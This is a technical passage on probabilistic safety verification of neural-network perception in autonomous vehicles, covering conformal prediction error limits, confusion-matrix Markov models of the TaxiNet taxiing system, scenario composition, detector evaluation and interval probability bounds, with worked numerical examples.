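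A counterexample is easier to confirm than a proof. If the verifier finds a collision when the sun is at 10 degrees and the obstacle is 20 m away, an engineer can recreate that scene and check what the real network does. Habeeb and colleagues cite studies in which most unsafe runs in simulation were also unsafe on a real track, and most safe runs stayed safe. This is good support for using these tools to find faults, but much weaker support for a claim that no faults exist.

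### When to model the scene

Most of these methods require white-box access because the verifier has to analyze the network's layers. A company that buys its perception software may not get the weights. Image-invariant regions don't require this access, but only in scenes with a few hundred edges.

The network and its images also have to be small. The closed-loop studies used images between 8 by 16 and 49 by 49 pixels, whereas the full TaxiNet takes colour images of 360 by 200. Each retrained network must be verified again, which can take hundreds of hours of computation. If the proof is based on an error limit or a contract instead, retraining requires only new measurements.

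Above all, this approach requires a scene that someone can describe. Runway markings have standard dimensions, and a warehouse owner can measure the shelves and control the lighting. In these settings, a geometric model can cover positions that nobody has photographed. On a public street, the list of hidden variables would have to include rain, parked vans, roadworks and pedestrians' clothing, and the proof would not cover anything missing from the list.

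## Deriving error limits from data with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a perception system's past errors to compute a limit that the next error will stay within with a stated probability. It does not require a known error distribution, a model of the scene, or access to the network's weights. If a separate proof shows that the vehicle is safe as long as its perception errors stay within the limit, the vehicle is safe with at least that probability.

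### The ranking rule

Suppose an engineer has measured n errors on images not used to train the network, and wants a limit that the next error exceeds with probability at most δ. Conformal prediction assumes that these n + 1 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable.

If all n + 1 errors were in order of size, the next error would be equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 places. It exceeds the mth smallest past error only if it occupies one of the n + 1 − m places above it. The probability of this is

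(n + 1 − m) / (n + 1),

which is at most δ if m ≥ (n + 1)(1 − δ). The smallest whole number that qualifies gives the tightest limit:

m = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Ties between errors can only lower the probability.

With 999 past errors and δ = 0.01, m is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the next error exceeds that only if it is among the ten largest of the 1,000 errors, which has a probability of 1%. The nine largest past errors don't affect the limit, even if one of them was 20 metres.

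When m is greater than n, no past error is large enough to serve as the limit, so the limit is infinite. A finite limit therefore needs at least 1/δ − 1 past errors, which is 99 when δ is 1% and 999,999 when δ is one in a million.

The 1% is an average over all the data sets that the engineer might have collected. If the errors are independent, the true rate at which new errors exceed the 990th smallest has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points from one data set to another. An unlucky engineer could easily get a limit that fails 1.5% of the time. Choosing a higher rank guards against this. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, uses a condition by Lin and Bansal which, applied to errors, becomes

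Σ C(n, i) δⁱ (1 − δ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,  summed over i from 0 to n − m.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i errors out of n. If the condition holds, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the data, new errors exceed the limit at a rate of at most δ. For 999 errors, δ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the engineer has to use the 995th smallest error as the limit instead of the 990th.

### Covering a whole run

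An error limit for single images is not enough for a proof about a whole run. If errors exceed the limit with probability 1% at each of 100 steps, every run could contain an error above the limit. Consecutive images are also not exchangeable, because the light and the vehicle's position change gradually from one to the next. Whole runs are exchangeable if the engineer draws their starting states and conditions independently from one distribution, even if the errors within a run depend strongly on one another.

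One option is to split the failure allowance between the steps and apply the ranking rule separately to the errors at each step. To keep the probability of a violation anywhere in 100 steps to 5%, the engineer allows 0.05% per step. A finite limit then needs at least 1,999 errors per step, and so at least 1,999 recorded runs. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that such limits become too loose to be practical as runs get longer.

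The alternative is to score each run by its largest error and apply the ranking rule to the scores. This needs only 19 runs, since ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, and the limit is the largest error in any of them. But with so few runs, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that more than 5% of future runs would exceed the limit. With 59 runs, that chance drops below 5%.

With 1,999 runs, the engineer can use either method. Splitting the allowance sets each step's limit at the largest error seen at that step in any run, so one freak error of 8 m sets the limit there. Scoring whole runs sets the limit at the 1,900th smallest score, so the 99 worst runs don't affect it, but the same limit applies at every step. Suppose errors stay below 0.5 m except during ten steps, when a shadow crosses the picture and they reach 3 m. Scoring whole runs then gives a limit of about 3 m at all 100 steps, while splitting the allowance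 keeps the limit near 0.5 m at the 90 steps without the shadow.

Cleaveland and colleagues combine the two by dividing each error by a weight for its step before taking the largest. In the shadow example, weights of 0.5 and 3 and a ranked score of 1.1 would give limits of 0.55 m in the quiet steps and 3.3 m in the shadow. The weights must come from a separate set of runs. Otherwise they would fit the calibration runs better than the next run, and the runs would no longer be exchangeable.

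An error limit that holds for the whole run can replace the fixed limit in a safety proof. In the taxiing example with wind, errors of at most 3 m kept the aircraft within 5 m of the centre-line. So if errors stay within 3 m throughout at least 95% of runs, the aircraft also stays within 5 m of the centre-line throughout at least 95% of runs.

### Scores other than distance

The ranking rule works for any numerical measure of perception error. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) encloses each detected obstacle in an ellipsoid and scores the detection by how much the ellipsoid must grow to contain every point of the real obstacle. If the ranking rule selects a score of 1.44, each axis grows by a factor of √1.44 = 1.2, and the controller avoids the enlarged shape. Enlarging the ellipsoid accounts for obstacles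 that are bigger than they appeared, but not for obstacles that the detector misses.

In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider robot arms whose fixed camera slips slightly in its mount. They score each run by the largest change the slip causes in the robot's commands, so they don't need to know the true state. However, a small score shows only that the commands barely change, and the original commands could still be unsafe. An engineer also has to specify how often each camera position occurs, and Huang and colleagues assume that all positions within set limits are equally likely.

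### Control with a noisy laser scanner

*Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (Yang, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) uses the ranking rule to design a controller. The controller drives a simulated one-tenth-scale car along a corridor 1.5 m wide and around a corner. The car senses the walls with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. Each scan has 64 beams with random noise, and a neural network estimates the car's position and heading from the scan.

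Applying the ranking rule to repeated scans from one known position limits the error at that position. During a drive, the controller has only the estimate, so it needs a limit that holds wherever the car might be. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, makes the same point about perception in general. Yang and colleagues therefore lay a grid over the possible states, apply the rule at each grid point, and take the largest of the resulting limits. To cover the states in between, they add

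(L_g L_h + 1)η,

where η is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, L_g limits how fast the scan changes with the state, and L_h limits how fast the estimate changes with the scan. They estimated these rates by sampling, so the true rates may be higher. L_g may not even exist near the corner, where a beam that slides past the inner edge jumps to a wall further away.

They trained the network on 400,000 scans and calibrated the limit on 12,500 more. For a target probability of 75%, the limit was 0.34. During the drives, 75% of errors were below 0.32, so the limit was slightly looser than necessary. The controller used a barrier function with a margin for error, of the kind Dean and colleagues developed. It kept the car safe in 93 of 100 runs of 30 seconds, compared with 16 for a barrier function without a margin.

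The theorem guarantees far less than the measured 93%. It gives a probability of 1 − δ for each interval between two updates of the controller, and (1 − δ)ᵐ for m intervals. With δ = 25%, the guaranteed probability falls to 5.6% after ten intervals. Yang and colleagues chose a margin of 0.35, only 0.01 above the error limit, and the controller must update before the car can cover the difference. At a top speed of 1.4 m/s, that means an update about every 7 milliseconds, or about 4,000 in 30 seconds, so the guaranteed probability for a whole run is practically zero. Guaranteeing 95% for the run would require about 78,000 calibration scans at every grid point. The experiment is good evidence that the margin helps, but the theory doesn't predict the 93%.

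### Limits that depend on the state

Perception errors often depend more on the vehicle's state, such as its position or speed, than on how long it has been moving. A camera image may blur at high speed, for example, no matter when the vehicle reaches that speed. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into regions and calibrates an error limit for each.

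Each run gets a score for each region, equal to its largest error while in that region. Splitting an overall failure allowance of 5% equally among the seven regions gives each one 0.05/7, or about 0.7%. The probability that a run exceeds the error limit in one or more regions is then at most 5%. Splitting by region requires at least 139 runs, whereas splitting the allowance over the experiment's 90 time steps would require at least 1,799.

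The regions are boxes, and a genetic algorithm chooses the cuts between them. It starts with many random sets of cuts, keeps the best half, combines and randomly alters those, and repeats. The best cuts give small error limits in regions that the vehicle visits often and early. Early errors matter more because the uncertainty they cause carries into every later step of the reachability analysis.

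Waite and colleagues used the mountain car as their test case, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must roll back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A network estimates the car's position from a grey image, and the controller receives the exact speed. They simulated 4,000 runs of up to 90 steps, half for calibration and half for testing. They used 500 of the calibration runs to choose the regions and the other 1,500 to set the limits, because using separate runs keeps the limits valid. The reachability tool Verisig then computed the set of states the car could be in at each step. A smaller set makes it easier to prove that the car avoids unsafe states.

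| Error limits | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One limit for the whole run | 0.939 | 1,066 seconds |
| Limits that vary with time | 0.225 | 1,044 seconds |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 | 9,745 seconds |
| Seven regions from the genetic algorithm | 0.115 | 5,249 seconds |

The track is 1.8 units long, so a set of 0.939 is too large to be very useful. Using regions made it much smaller, but their position matters as well as their number. With equal regions, going from four to five increased the largest set from 0.230 to 0.520. Regions also slow the computation, because the tool has to follow each possibility separately whenever the reachable set straddles a boundary.

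In the follow-up, Geng and colleagues report a smaller advantage for regions over time-based limits. When they used 200 runs instead of 100 to choose the weights for the time-based method, its largest set shrank from 0.225 to 0.177. Seven regions still did better, with a total reachable-set size over 90 steps of 4.360, compared with 5.508 for the time-based method. But the computation took 256 hours instead of 48, and with only two or three regions the total was larger than with the best time-based limits. Letting the algorithm give each region its own share of the failure allowance made almost no difference with seven regions. For a small racing car with LiDAR, they divided two state variables into regions and again report smaller sets than with time-based limits.

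### What the data must represent

Conformal prediction doesn't require a known distribution, as long as the distribution is the same in calibration and testing. Waite and colleagues trained their network on images with different levels of contrast, then blurred the images in the 4,000 runs to show that the method can handle noise that was absent from training. The guarantee still applied because the calibration and test runs had the same blur. It would not have applied if only the test images had been blurred.

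The stated probability is also an average, so it can hide a place where perception always fails. For instance, the 150 m stretch where TaxiNet made the aircraft veer off would be 5% of a 3 km runway, so a limit that holds for 95% of images could fail on every image in that stretch. Scoring whole runs would reveal the problem, since every run that passes through the stretch would get a high score. But if one run in twenty takes place in fog, a limit that holds for 95% of runs could still fail in every foggy run.

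In the mountain car example, the 5% allowance for violations is an average over all the recorded runs, which started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, so the violation rate can be higher for some starting positions. The reachable sets in the table cover only starts between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of the range. If all the violations happened in runs from that fifth, they could affect 25% of those runs without breaking the overall guarantee.

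Separate limits for different conditions can prevent this, if the engineer knows which conditions matter and has enough data for each. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) tests robots whose sensors fail to detect glass or hidden obstacles, or drift by half a metre. Standard conformal prediction uses one limit for all of these settings, and the paper proposes a score that adapts to the context.

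Hu instead restricts the guarantee to situations in which the system's inference is likely to be reliable. He studies a car that has to infer whether a person is about to cross the road. If that inference fails in a few situations, ordinary conformal prediction can reach the required probability only by shrinking the set of certified states everywhere. In simulation, Hu's method gave the car more freedom to move than ordinary conformal prediction did. But the safety filter can be used only in the situations the guarantee covers, so the car needs another way to stay safe in the rest.

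The error limits also depend on the controller, because it determines which states the vehicle visits. Waite and colleagues assume that the calibration runs used the same controller as the final system, and they leave other cases to future work. Dividing the state space into regions doesn't remove this assumption. Suppose a large error has a 0.5% chance of occurring at each step in a region, independently of the other steps. A controller that crosses the region in 10 steps has at least one such error in 4.9% of runs, while one that takes 40 steps has at least one in 18.2%. An engineer who slows the vehicle down to make it safer would therefore need to record new runs and calibrate again.

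*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) calibrates pre-trained object detectors with a procedure meant to withstand changes in the states a robot visits. In principle, an engineer can obtain this robustness by scoring each test building by the largest error at any position in it, including positions that no recorded run passed through. The limit then holds for any route, provided that new buildings are exchangeable with the test buildings. It will usually be looser than a limit based only on recorded runs, because it also covers positions that a well-designed controller would avoid.

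### Allowing for a limited shift

Robust conformal prediction extends the guarantee to conditions that differ by a limited amount from those in which the calibration data was collected. Let C be the ordinary limit, and suppose the new conditions add at most r to any error. A new error can exceed C + r only if the same error under the old conditions would have exceeded C, so C + r is a valid limit with the same probability. For example, if the limit on clear days is 1 m and haze adds at most 0.5 m to any error, the limit for hazy days is 1.5 m.

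Some shifts leave most errors unchanged but make a few much larger. If a share ρ of the errors can change by any amount, the probability of exceeding the limit rises by at most ρ. The engineer can compensate by replacing δ with δ − ρ in the ranking rule. With 999 past errors, δ = 5% and ρ = 2%, the limit is the 970th smallest error instead of the 950th. If ρ is as large as δ, no finite limit is possible.

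TaxiNet's errors can change too much for this correction to work. Its heading accuracy was 37 percentage points lower on dark images than on bright ones, so at least 37% of the errors must have changed, far more than a 5% allowance can cover.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh et al., 2026) tests robust conformal prediction on a simulated vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The errors are in predictions of the obstacles' motion, not in estimates from a camera, but the correction to the limit works the same way. The vehicle observes the obstacles' sideways speed, and a generative model produces synthetic prediction errors for that speed. Calibrating on these errors reduces the shift, and the correction r covers the remaining difference between synthetic and real errors.

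The experiments used ten environments that differed more and more from the original calibration data. The generative model was trained on five of them, and the error limits were meant to hold with 90% probability. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, limits from the original data led to frequent safety violations, and limits from synthetic data without the correction led to some. With the correction, the limits held at the target rate in all ten environments, and there were almost no safety violations. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when the uncorrected limits failed, so a low collision rate is weak evidence that a limit is valid.

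The correction requires a value for r, which Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge nobody can determine without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs in the new environment, or calculate a bound from the generative model's errors on a small dataset from that environment. When no such data exist, they pool data from the most similar environments they have. These estimates can be too low. Pooling was also more likely to work in their tests than it would be in conditions beyond the recorded range, because four of the five environments that the model had not trained on lay between two that it had.

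This method replaces a limit on the error with a limit on how much the errors can change. The new limit is easier to defend when the change is small and well understood, such as a slightly dirtier lens. For an airport's first snowfall, an engineer would need labelled images of snow to estimate r, and with enough of those it would be simpler to calibrate on them directly.

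## Building a probability model of perception from test data

A probability model accounts for how often errors occur, whereas an error limit treats every error below it alike. An engineer counts how often the network makes each error on test images, uses those frequencies as the probabilities of the same errors in operation, and computes how likely the vehicle is to reach an error state. This calculation requires the known-distribution assumption, which is that perception errors follow one fixed distribution and that the test images give an accurate estimate of it.

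### Counting the mistakes

Păsăreanu and colleagues count errors by class, using the five positions and three headings in their taxiing model, because nobody can count them separately at every exact position and heading. Each position class is 3.2 m wide. The "straight" class covers headings within about 11.7 degrees of the centre-line's direction, and "left" and "right" cover the rest, up to 35 degrees. TaxiNet's average errors are 1.185 m in position and 7.86 degrees in heading.

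They then ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and headings and entered the results in confusion matrices. A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each class the network can report. This is the one for heading, with each count's share of its row:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
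| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

The shares become the model's probabilities. With C(s, ŝ) for the number of images in which the true class is s and the network reports ŝ,

α(s, ŝ) = C(s, ŝ) / (number of images with true class s).

The network recognises nearly all left headings but only about half of the right ones, and Păsăreanu and colleagues think the camera's position may explain the difference. The network classifies the heading as left in 10.7% of the images in which the aircraft points right. This mistake is dangerous because the controller may respond by steering further right.

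A second matrix covers position. The network recognises 84.2% of positions on the centre-line, but only 25.4% of those in the leftmost class and 35.6% in the rightmost. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute this to training mainly on runs that follow the centre-line. Their table includes eight images in which the network mistakes one side of the centre-line for the other, although they say it never does.

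No image with a left heading was reported as "right", so the model gives that mistake a probability of exactly zero, although more images might have revealed it. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses ranges instead of exact probabilities.

The choice of classes also affects the counts. The matrix records a mistake if the aircraft points 11 degrees right and the network reports 12, because those headings are in different classes, but it records a correct answer if the aircraft points 10 degrees left and the network reports 10 degrees right, because those are in the same class. Every heading in a class also gets the same probabilities, although the network is probably more likely to report "right" at 11 degrees right than at 11 degrees left.

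### Adding the controller and the dynamics

The next step joins these probabilities to the controller and the dynamics. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one, with fixed probabilities. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, ŝ),  summed over every estimate ŝ for which f(s, π(ŝ)) = s′.

Several different reports can lead to the same command, and the sum adds up their probabilities.

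If the network reports that the aircraft is on the centre-line, the controller steers against the reported heading. If the network reports that the aircraft is to the left, the controller turns right, unless the reported heading is already "right", in which case it goes straight on. The controller does the reverse when the reported position is to the right.

The dynamics are just as coarse. A turn changes the heading by one class, and an aircraft that points right and goes straight moves one position to the right. At 5 m/s and a heading of 23 degrees, an aircraft needs about 1.6 seconds to move 3.2 m sideways, so one step of the model represents many camera images in the real system.

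### Two steps by hand

If the aircraft starts on the centre-line, pointing straight ahead, the network outputs "centre" with probability 0.842, "left" with 0.010 and "right" with 0.148. To keep the model simple, Păsăreanu and colleagues treat errors in position and heading as independent, so their probabilities multiply.

The controller turns right if the network reports "centre" and a left heading, or a position to the left and a heading that is straight or left. The probability of a right turn is therefore

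0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.2658.

In the same way, the probability of a left turn is

0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × (0.675 + 0.021) = 0.1207.

Otherwise the aircraft stays where it is, and no second step from there can break the heading limit.

After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the centre-line and points right. A second right turn breaks the limit. The probabilities now come from different rows of the matrices:

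0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.0368.

After a left turn, a second left turn would break the limit. The network would have to mistake a position on the left for one on the right and a left heading for a straight one, which has a probability of 0.001 × 0.043 = 0.00004. The chance of a heading violation within two steps is

0.2658 × 0.0368 + 0.1207 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.0098, or 0.98%.

About 95% of this comes from a single sequence in which the network outputs "on the centre-line, pointing left" twice in a row. Reproducing the result with the published PRISM code requires setting N to 3, because the code starts counting at 1 and the aircraft moves only while the count is below N.

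The aircraft needs at least three steps to leave the taxiway. The same arithmetic gives a 0.91% chance of leaving on the right within three steps and a 0.006% chance of leaving on the left. The network recognises left headings almost twice as often as right ones, but the aircraft is more than 160 times as likely to run off on the right, because leaving the taxiway takes several mistakes in succession. PRISM computes these probabilities for a run of about 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

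### What the frequencies add

An engineer could instead ignore the frequencies in this data and let M(s) contain every estimate the network gave at least once in state s. A model checker would then find the two-step run above and report that an error state is reachable. It would report the same result if the network had mistaken a right heading for a left one in only one image instead of 211.

The difference matters when engineers improve a system. Suppose retraining cuts this confusion from 10.7% to 0.1%, and the network recognises those headings correctly instead. The two-step risk falls from 0.98% to about 0.02%, while the set-based model's result doesn't change. However, the set-based model needs fewer assumptions, because it covers these mistakes in any order and with any frequency.

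A probability of failure also needs a time limit. In this Markov chain, the aircraft can reach an error state from any state, so it will eventually reach one with probability 1. Any lower probability applies only to a stated number of steps.

### When errors occur together

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume a fixed distribution of images and representative, independent samples, and they describe relaxing these assumptions as challenging but important.

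The Markov chain also assumes that, given the true state at each step, an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at the next. A confusion matrix can't test this assumption, because its counts are the same whatever order the images came in.

As an invented example, suppose a car crashes if its network makes three consecutive errors, and the network errs on 0.5% of images. If the errors are independent, the network gets any given three consecutive frames wrong with probability 0.005³, and the chance of a crash during a 1,000-frame trip is about 0.012%.

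Now suppose that 1% of trips take place in fog, and that the network errs on half the images in fog and none otherwise. The overall error rate is still 0.5%. But a thousand frames with a 50% error rate almost certainly include three errors in a row, so nearly every foggy trip ends in a crash. The chance of a crash on a randomly chosen trip is about 1%, roughly 80 times the estimate for independent errors.

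Errors can also persist without fog. Suppose each error has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, perhaps because the same shadow is still in view, and new errors start rarely enough to keep the average error rate at 0.5%. About one trip in three then includes three consecutive errors.

| How the errors occur (0.5% of frames on average) | Trips with three consecutive errors |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.012% |
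| Only in the 1% of trips made in fog | 1% |
| Each error continues into the next frame with 90% probability | About 33% |

Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If a single error caused a crash, the vehicle would crash on 99.3% of trips if errors were independent, but on only 1% if they were confined to fog. The effect of the assumption depends on how many errors the vehicle can survive and how quickly it recovers.

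Research on road vehicles supports the concern about the timing of perception errors. For a car that estimates its distance from an obstacle, *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) predicts that overestimates at neighbouring moments will be positively correlated. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car followed another vehicle, and the share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short.

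A series of errors can also cause a failure that no single error would. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception component is safe, describes a car waiting to turn left across traffic. If the car repeatedly gets an oncoming vehicle's position wrong, it may misjudge that vehicle's speed and turn in front of it. Engineers usually measure a detector's errors one frame at a time, so the paper calls for an explicit formula that links frame errors to the probability of a dangerous sequence. The formula may differ between driving conditions.

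### One model for each environment

If fog or darkness makes errors occur together, an engineer can build a separate model for each condition. Watson and colleagues did this for TaxiNet by splitting the test images into bright and dark. They also counted position and heading jointly, which removes the assumption that errors in the two are independent.

The counts for bright and dark images are very different. When the aircraft was on the centre-line and pointed straight ahead, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and reported a left heading in 44. It classified 499 dark images correctly and reported a left heading in 621. The 30.4% in the pooled heading matrix lies between the two error rates and is not accurate for either kind of image.

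A scenario in their method is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, 20 in the case of TaxiNet. For each scenario, they compute a summary with two parts. The vector b holds the probability of an error from each starting state, and the matrix A holds the probabilities of ending in each of the other states. If one scenario follows another, the summary of the pair is

A = A₁A₂,  b = b₁ + A₁b₂.

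The aircraft can fail in the first scenario, or survive it and fail in the second. In an example from the paper, a system in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, stays in state 1 with probability 0.6 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, it fails with probability 0.1. If the same scenario occurs twice, a system that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

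In the TaxiNet analysis, the aircraft starts on the centre-line, pointing straight ahead, with a probability of at least 90%. The calculation allows the other 10% to fall on the worst possible starting states:

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Largest probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled images | Pooled images | 30.7% |

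Most of the 3.0% comes from bad starting positions and headings. According to Watson and colleagues, the chance of an error over 40 bright steps is 0.9% for an aircraft that always starts on the centre-line, pointing straight ahead, and 22.1% for one that starts at the right-hand edge, pointing right. The model that Păsăreanu and colleagues built from all the images together gives a higher risk from the centre-line, 0.98%, after only two steps.

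The order of the scenarios matters too. A badly placed aircraft can usually recover in good light before darkness falls, but if it starts in the dark, it may fail before the light improves.

Pooling the images hides these differences, but here it changes the average risk only slightly. TaxiNet's accuracy on bright, dark and pooled images implies that about 43% of the images were bright. If 43% of trips were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average risk would be roughly 33%, close to the pooled model's 30.7%. In the fog example, the same kind of pooling gave a risk 80 times too low. An engineer can't tell how much pooling distorts the average risk without building a separate model for each condition.

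### Unknown sequences of conditions

An engineer may not know how many scenarios a trip will include, or in what order. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition φ on the probabilities of the starting states with two properties. If φ holds at the start of any scenario, the chance of an error in that scenario is at most ε. If no error occurs, φ holds again at the end. The chance of an error over k scenarios, in any order, is then at most

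1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ,

because the aircraft survives each scenario with probability at least 1 − ε, given that it survived the ones before.

For bright scenarios alone, ε = 0.01 works and gives a bound of 9.6% for ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the paper uses ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 52% for two scenarios and 97% for ten. These bounds are correct but too loose to be of much practical use.

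A second test used a simulated model racing car with a LiDAR sensor, and each type of track segment served as a scenario. Starting from good positions, the car had at most a 6.9% chance of an error over four right turns and a 33.8% chance over four left turns. The probability model gives a zero chance of an error over any number of straight segments in a row. Engineers could conclude that the car may be ready for a clockwise circuit but not an anticlockwise one. They need data only for the three kinds of segment, not for every track the car might drive on.

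Composition also saves computing time. Summarising the TaxiNet scenarios took about 80 seconds, and combining them took almost no additional time. Analysing a sequence of 64 bright scenarios directly in PRISM took 482 seconds.

### What separate models still assume

An expert must name a finite set of conditions and supply test data for every state under each condition. TaxiNet's model has 15 states, excluding error states, so covering four kinds of weather at five levels of light would require 300 groups of images. No guarantee covers a condition left off the list, including the guarantee that holds for scenarios in any order.

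The method also requires conditions to change in jumps. It allows a bright scenario to precede a dark one, but not the gradual change between them at dusk. Watson and colleagues leave continuous changes to future work.

Within each condition, the probabilities depend only on the aircraft's class of position and heading, so the model still treats successive errors as independent given the state. Separating bright from dark images doesn't account for the aircraft's own shadow, which disrupted an early version of TaxiNet on sunny afternoons. The shadow stays in view from one image to the next, and all those images may belong to the bright set. An engineer can add a condition for such a cause, but only after identifying it as a possibility.

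In the racing example, the controller also receives error-free information about which kind of segment the car is on. A real car would have to infer this from its sensors, and its mistakes would add to the risk. Watson and colleagues advise taking their error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are so abstract.

### Object detectors

A confusion matrix can also describe a detector that misses objects, which an error limit in metres cannot. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray developed this approach in papers from 2021 and 2023. Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* brings the papers together. They add an "empty" class to the matrix, so that a missed pedestrian counts as a pedestrian reported as empty.

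Their example is a car that must stop before a crossing if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. To get the probabilities, they ran PointPillars, a LiDAR detector, on nuScenes, a collection of recorded urban drives. PointPillars recognised 63% of 23,500 labelled pedestrians, mistook 3% for other objects and missed 34%.

Engineers often tune a detector to miss as few pedestrians as possible, even if it then reports some who aren't there. That can make the system worse by this car's requirements, because the car would stop when no pedestrian is there. The best balance between missed and false detections depends on the requirement and the controller.

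A car that stops for a group of pedestrians does not need to detect every one of them, so Badithela and colleagues built a second matrix whose classes are statements such as "there is a pedestrian at this distance". By that measure, the detector correctly reported the presence of pedestrians about 75% of the time. But the detector counted as correct if it detected a pedestrian beside or behind the car, even if it missed the one in front. When they divided each distance band into patches about as wide as a car, the figure fell back to 63%.

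The calculation can also run in reverse, to find how accurate the detector must be to meet a safety target. In their example, if a car one unit from the crossing must behave correctly with a probability of at least 89.1% when a pedestrian is waiting, the detector must recognise pedestrians at least 95.7% of the time. The 95.7% figure is an estimate, because it relies on a straight-line bound that they fitted to sampled cases.

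Badithela and colleagues' model treats detections as independent between objects and between frames. This can understate the risk when, for example, a parked van hides a pedestrian for several frames. Tracking can reduce the risk, because a car with a record of a pedestrian from the previous frame can tolerate a missed detection in the next one. The probabilities they report are far below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that they say such applications often require, but they expect tracking and better detectors to improve them.

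## Replacing exact probabilities with ranges

The probabilities in a confusion matrix are estimates from a finite number of images, so the true failure probability may be higher than the one computed from them. An engineer can allow for this by replacing each probability with a range that very likely contains the true value and computing the highest failure probability that the ranges permit.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

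Suppose a network makes a certain error in k of n independent images. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from p_low to p_high, the error rates at which the observed count would be only just believable:

P(k or more errors) = α/2 if the true rate is p_low,
P(k or fewer errors) = α/2 if the true rate is p_high.

With α = 0.05, at least 95% of data sets produce an interval that contains the true rate, whatever that rate is. Simpler formulas rely on approximations that can fail for small counts.

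TaxiNet reported a straight heading in 4.3% (91 of 2,101) of the images in which the aircraft pointed left. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 3.5% to 5.3%. If the true rate were 5.3%, only one data set in forty would contain 91 errors or fewer.

If the error never occurred, the lower end is zero and the upper end solves (1 − p)ⁿ = α/2. For 200 images, the upper end is 1.8%. So an error absent from 200 images might still occur once in every 55 images, or about every five seconds at ten images a second.

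Păsăreanu and colleagues set the probability of reporting a left heading as right to exactly zero, but the 2,101 images are consistent with an error rate of up to 0.18%. With an exact zero, a model checker ignores every run that includes the error, however dangerous that run would be.

The ranges make little difference for TaxiNet's common errors. The 0.98% risk of a heading violation within two steps came almost entirely from two false reports of a left heading, with probabilities of 30.4% and 10.7%. Raising both to the top of their ranges, 31.5% and 12.1%, increases the risk to about 1.15%. The difference between bright and dark images was far larger, and no range computed from bright images accounts for it.

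### Choosing the worst probabilities

A Markov model that uses ranges instead of exact probabilities is called an interval Markov decision process, or IMDP. For each state and available action, it gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability of every possible next state. The lower limits must add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, or no set of probabilities could satisfy them.

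As an invented example, suppose a vehicle is either near the centre-line or far from it, and can also enter an error state:

| Present state | Next: near | Next: far | Next: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 87–95% | 4–12% | 0–2% |
| Far | 60–80% | 10–30% | 5–15% |

A model checker finds the highest probability of an error within two steps by working backwards. With one step left, the highest probability is 2% from the near state and 15% from the far state.

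With two steps left, it uses a simple procedure that Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, describe. It first gives each next state its lower limit. From the near state, that uses 87% + 4% + 0% = 91% and leaves 9%. It then assigns the rest to the most dangerous next states first. The error state takes 2% and reaches its limit. The far state takes the remaining 7%, which brings it to 11%, just short of its limit of 12%. The highest probability of an error is therefore

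0.02 + 0.11 × 0.15 + 0.87 × 0.02 = 0.0539, or 5.4%.

With the middle value of each range, the answer would be 2.7%.

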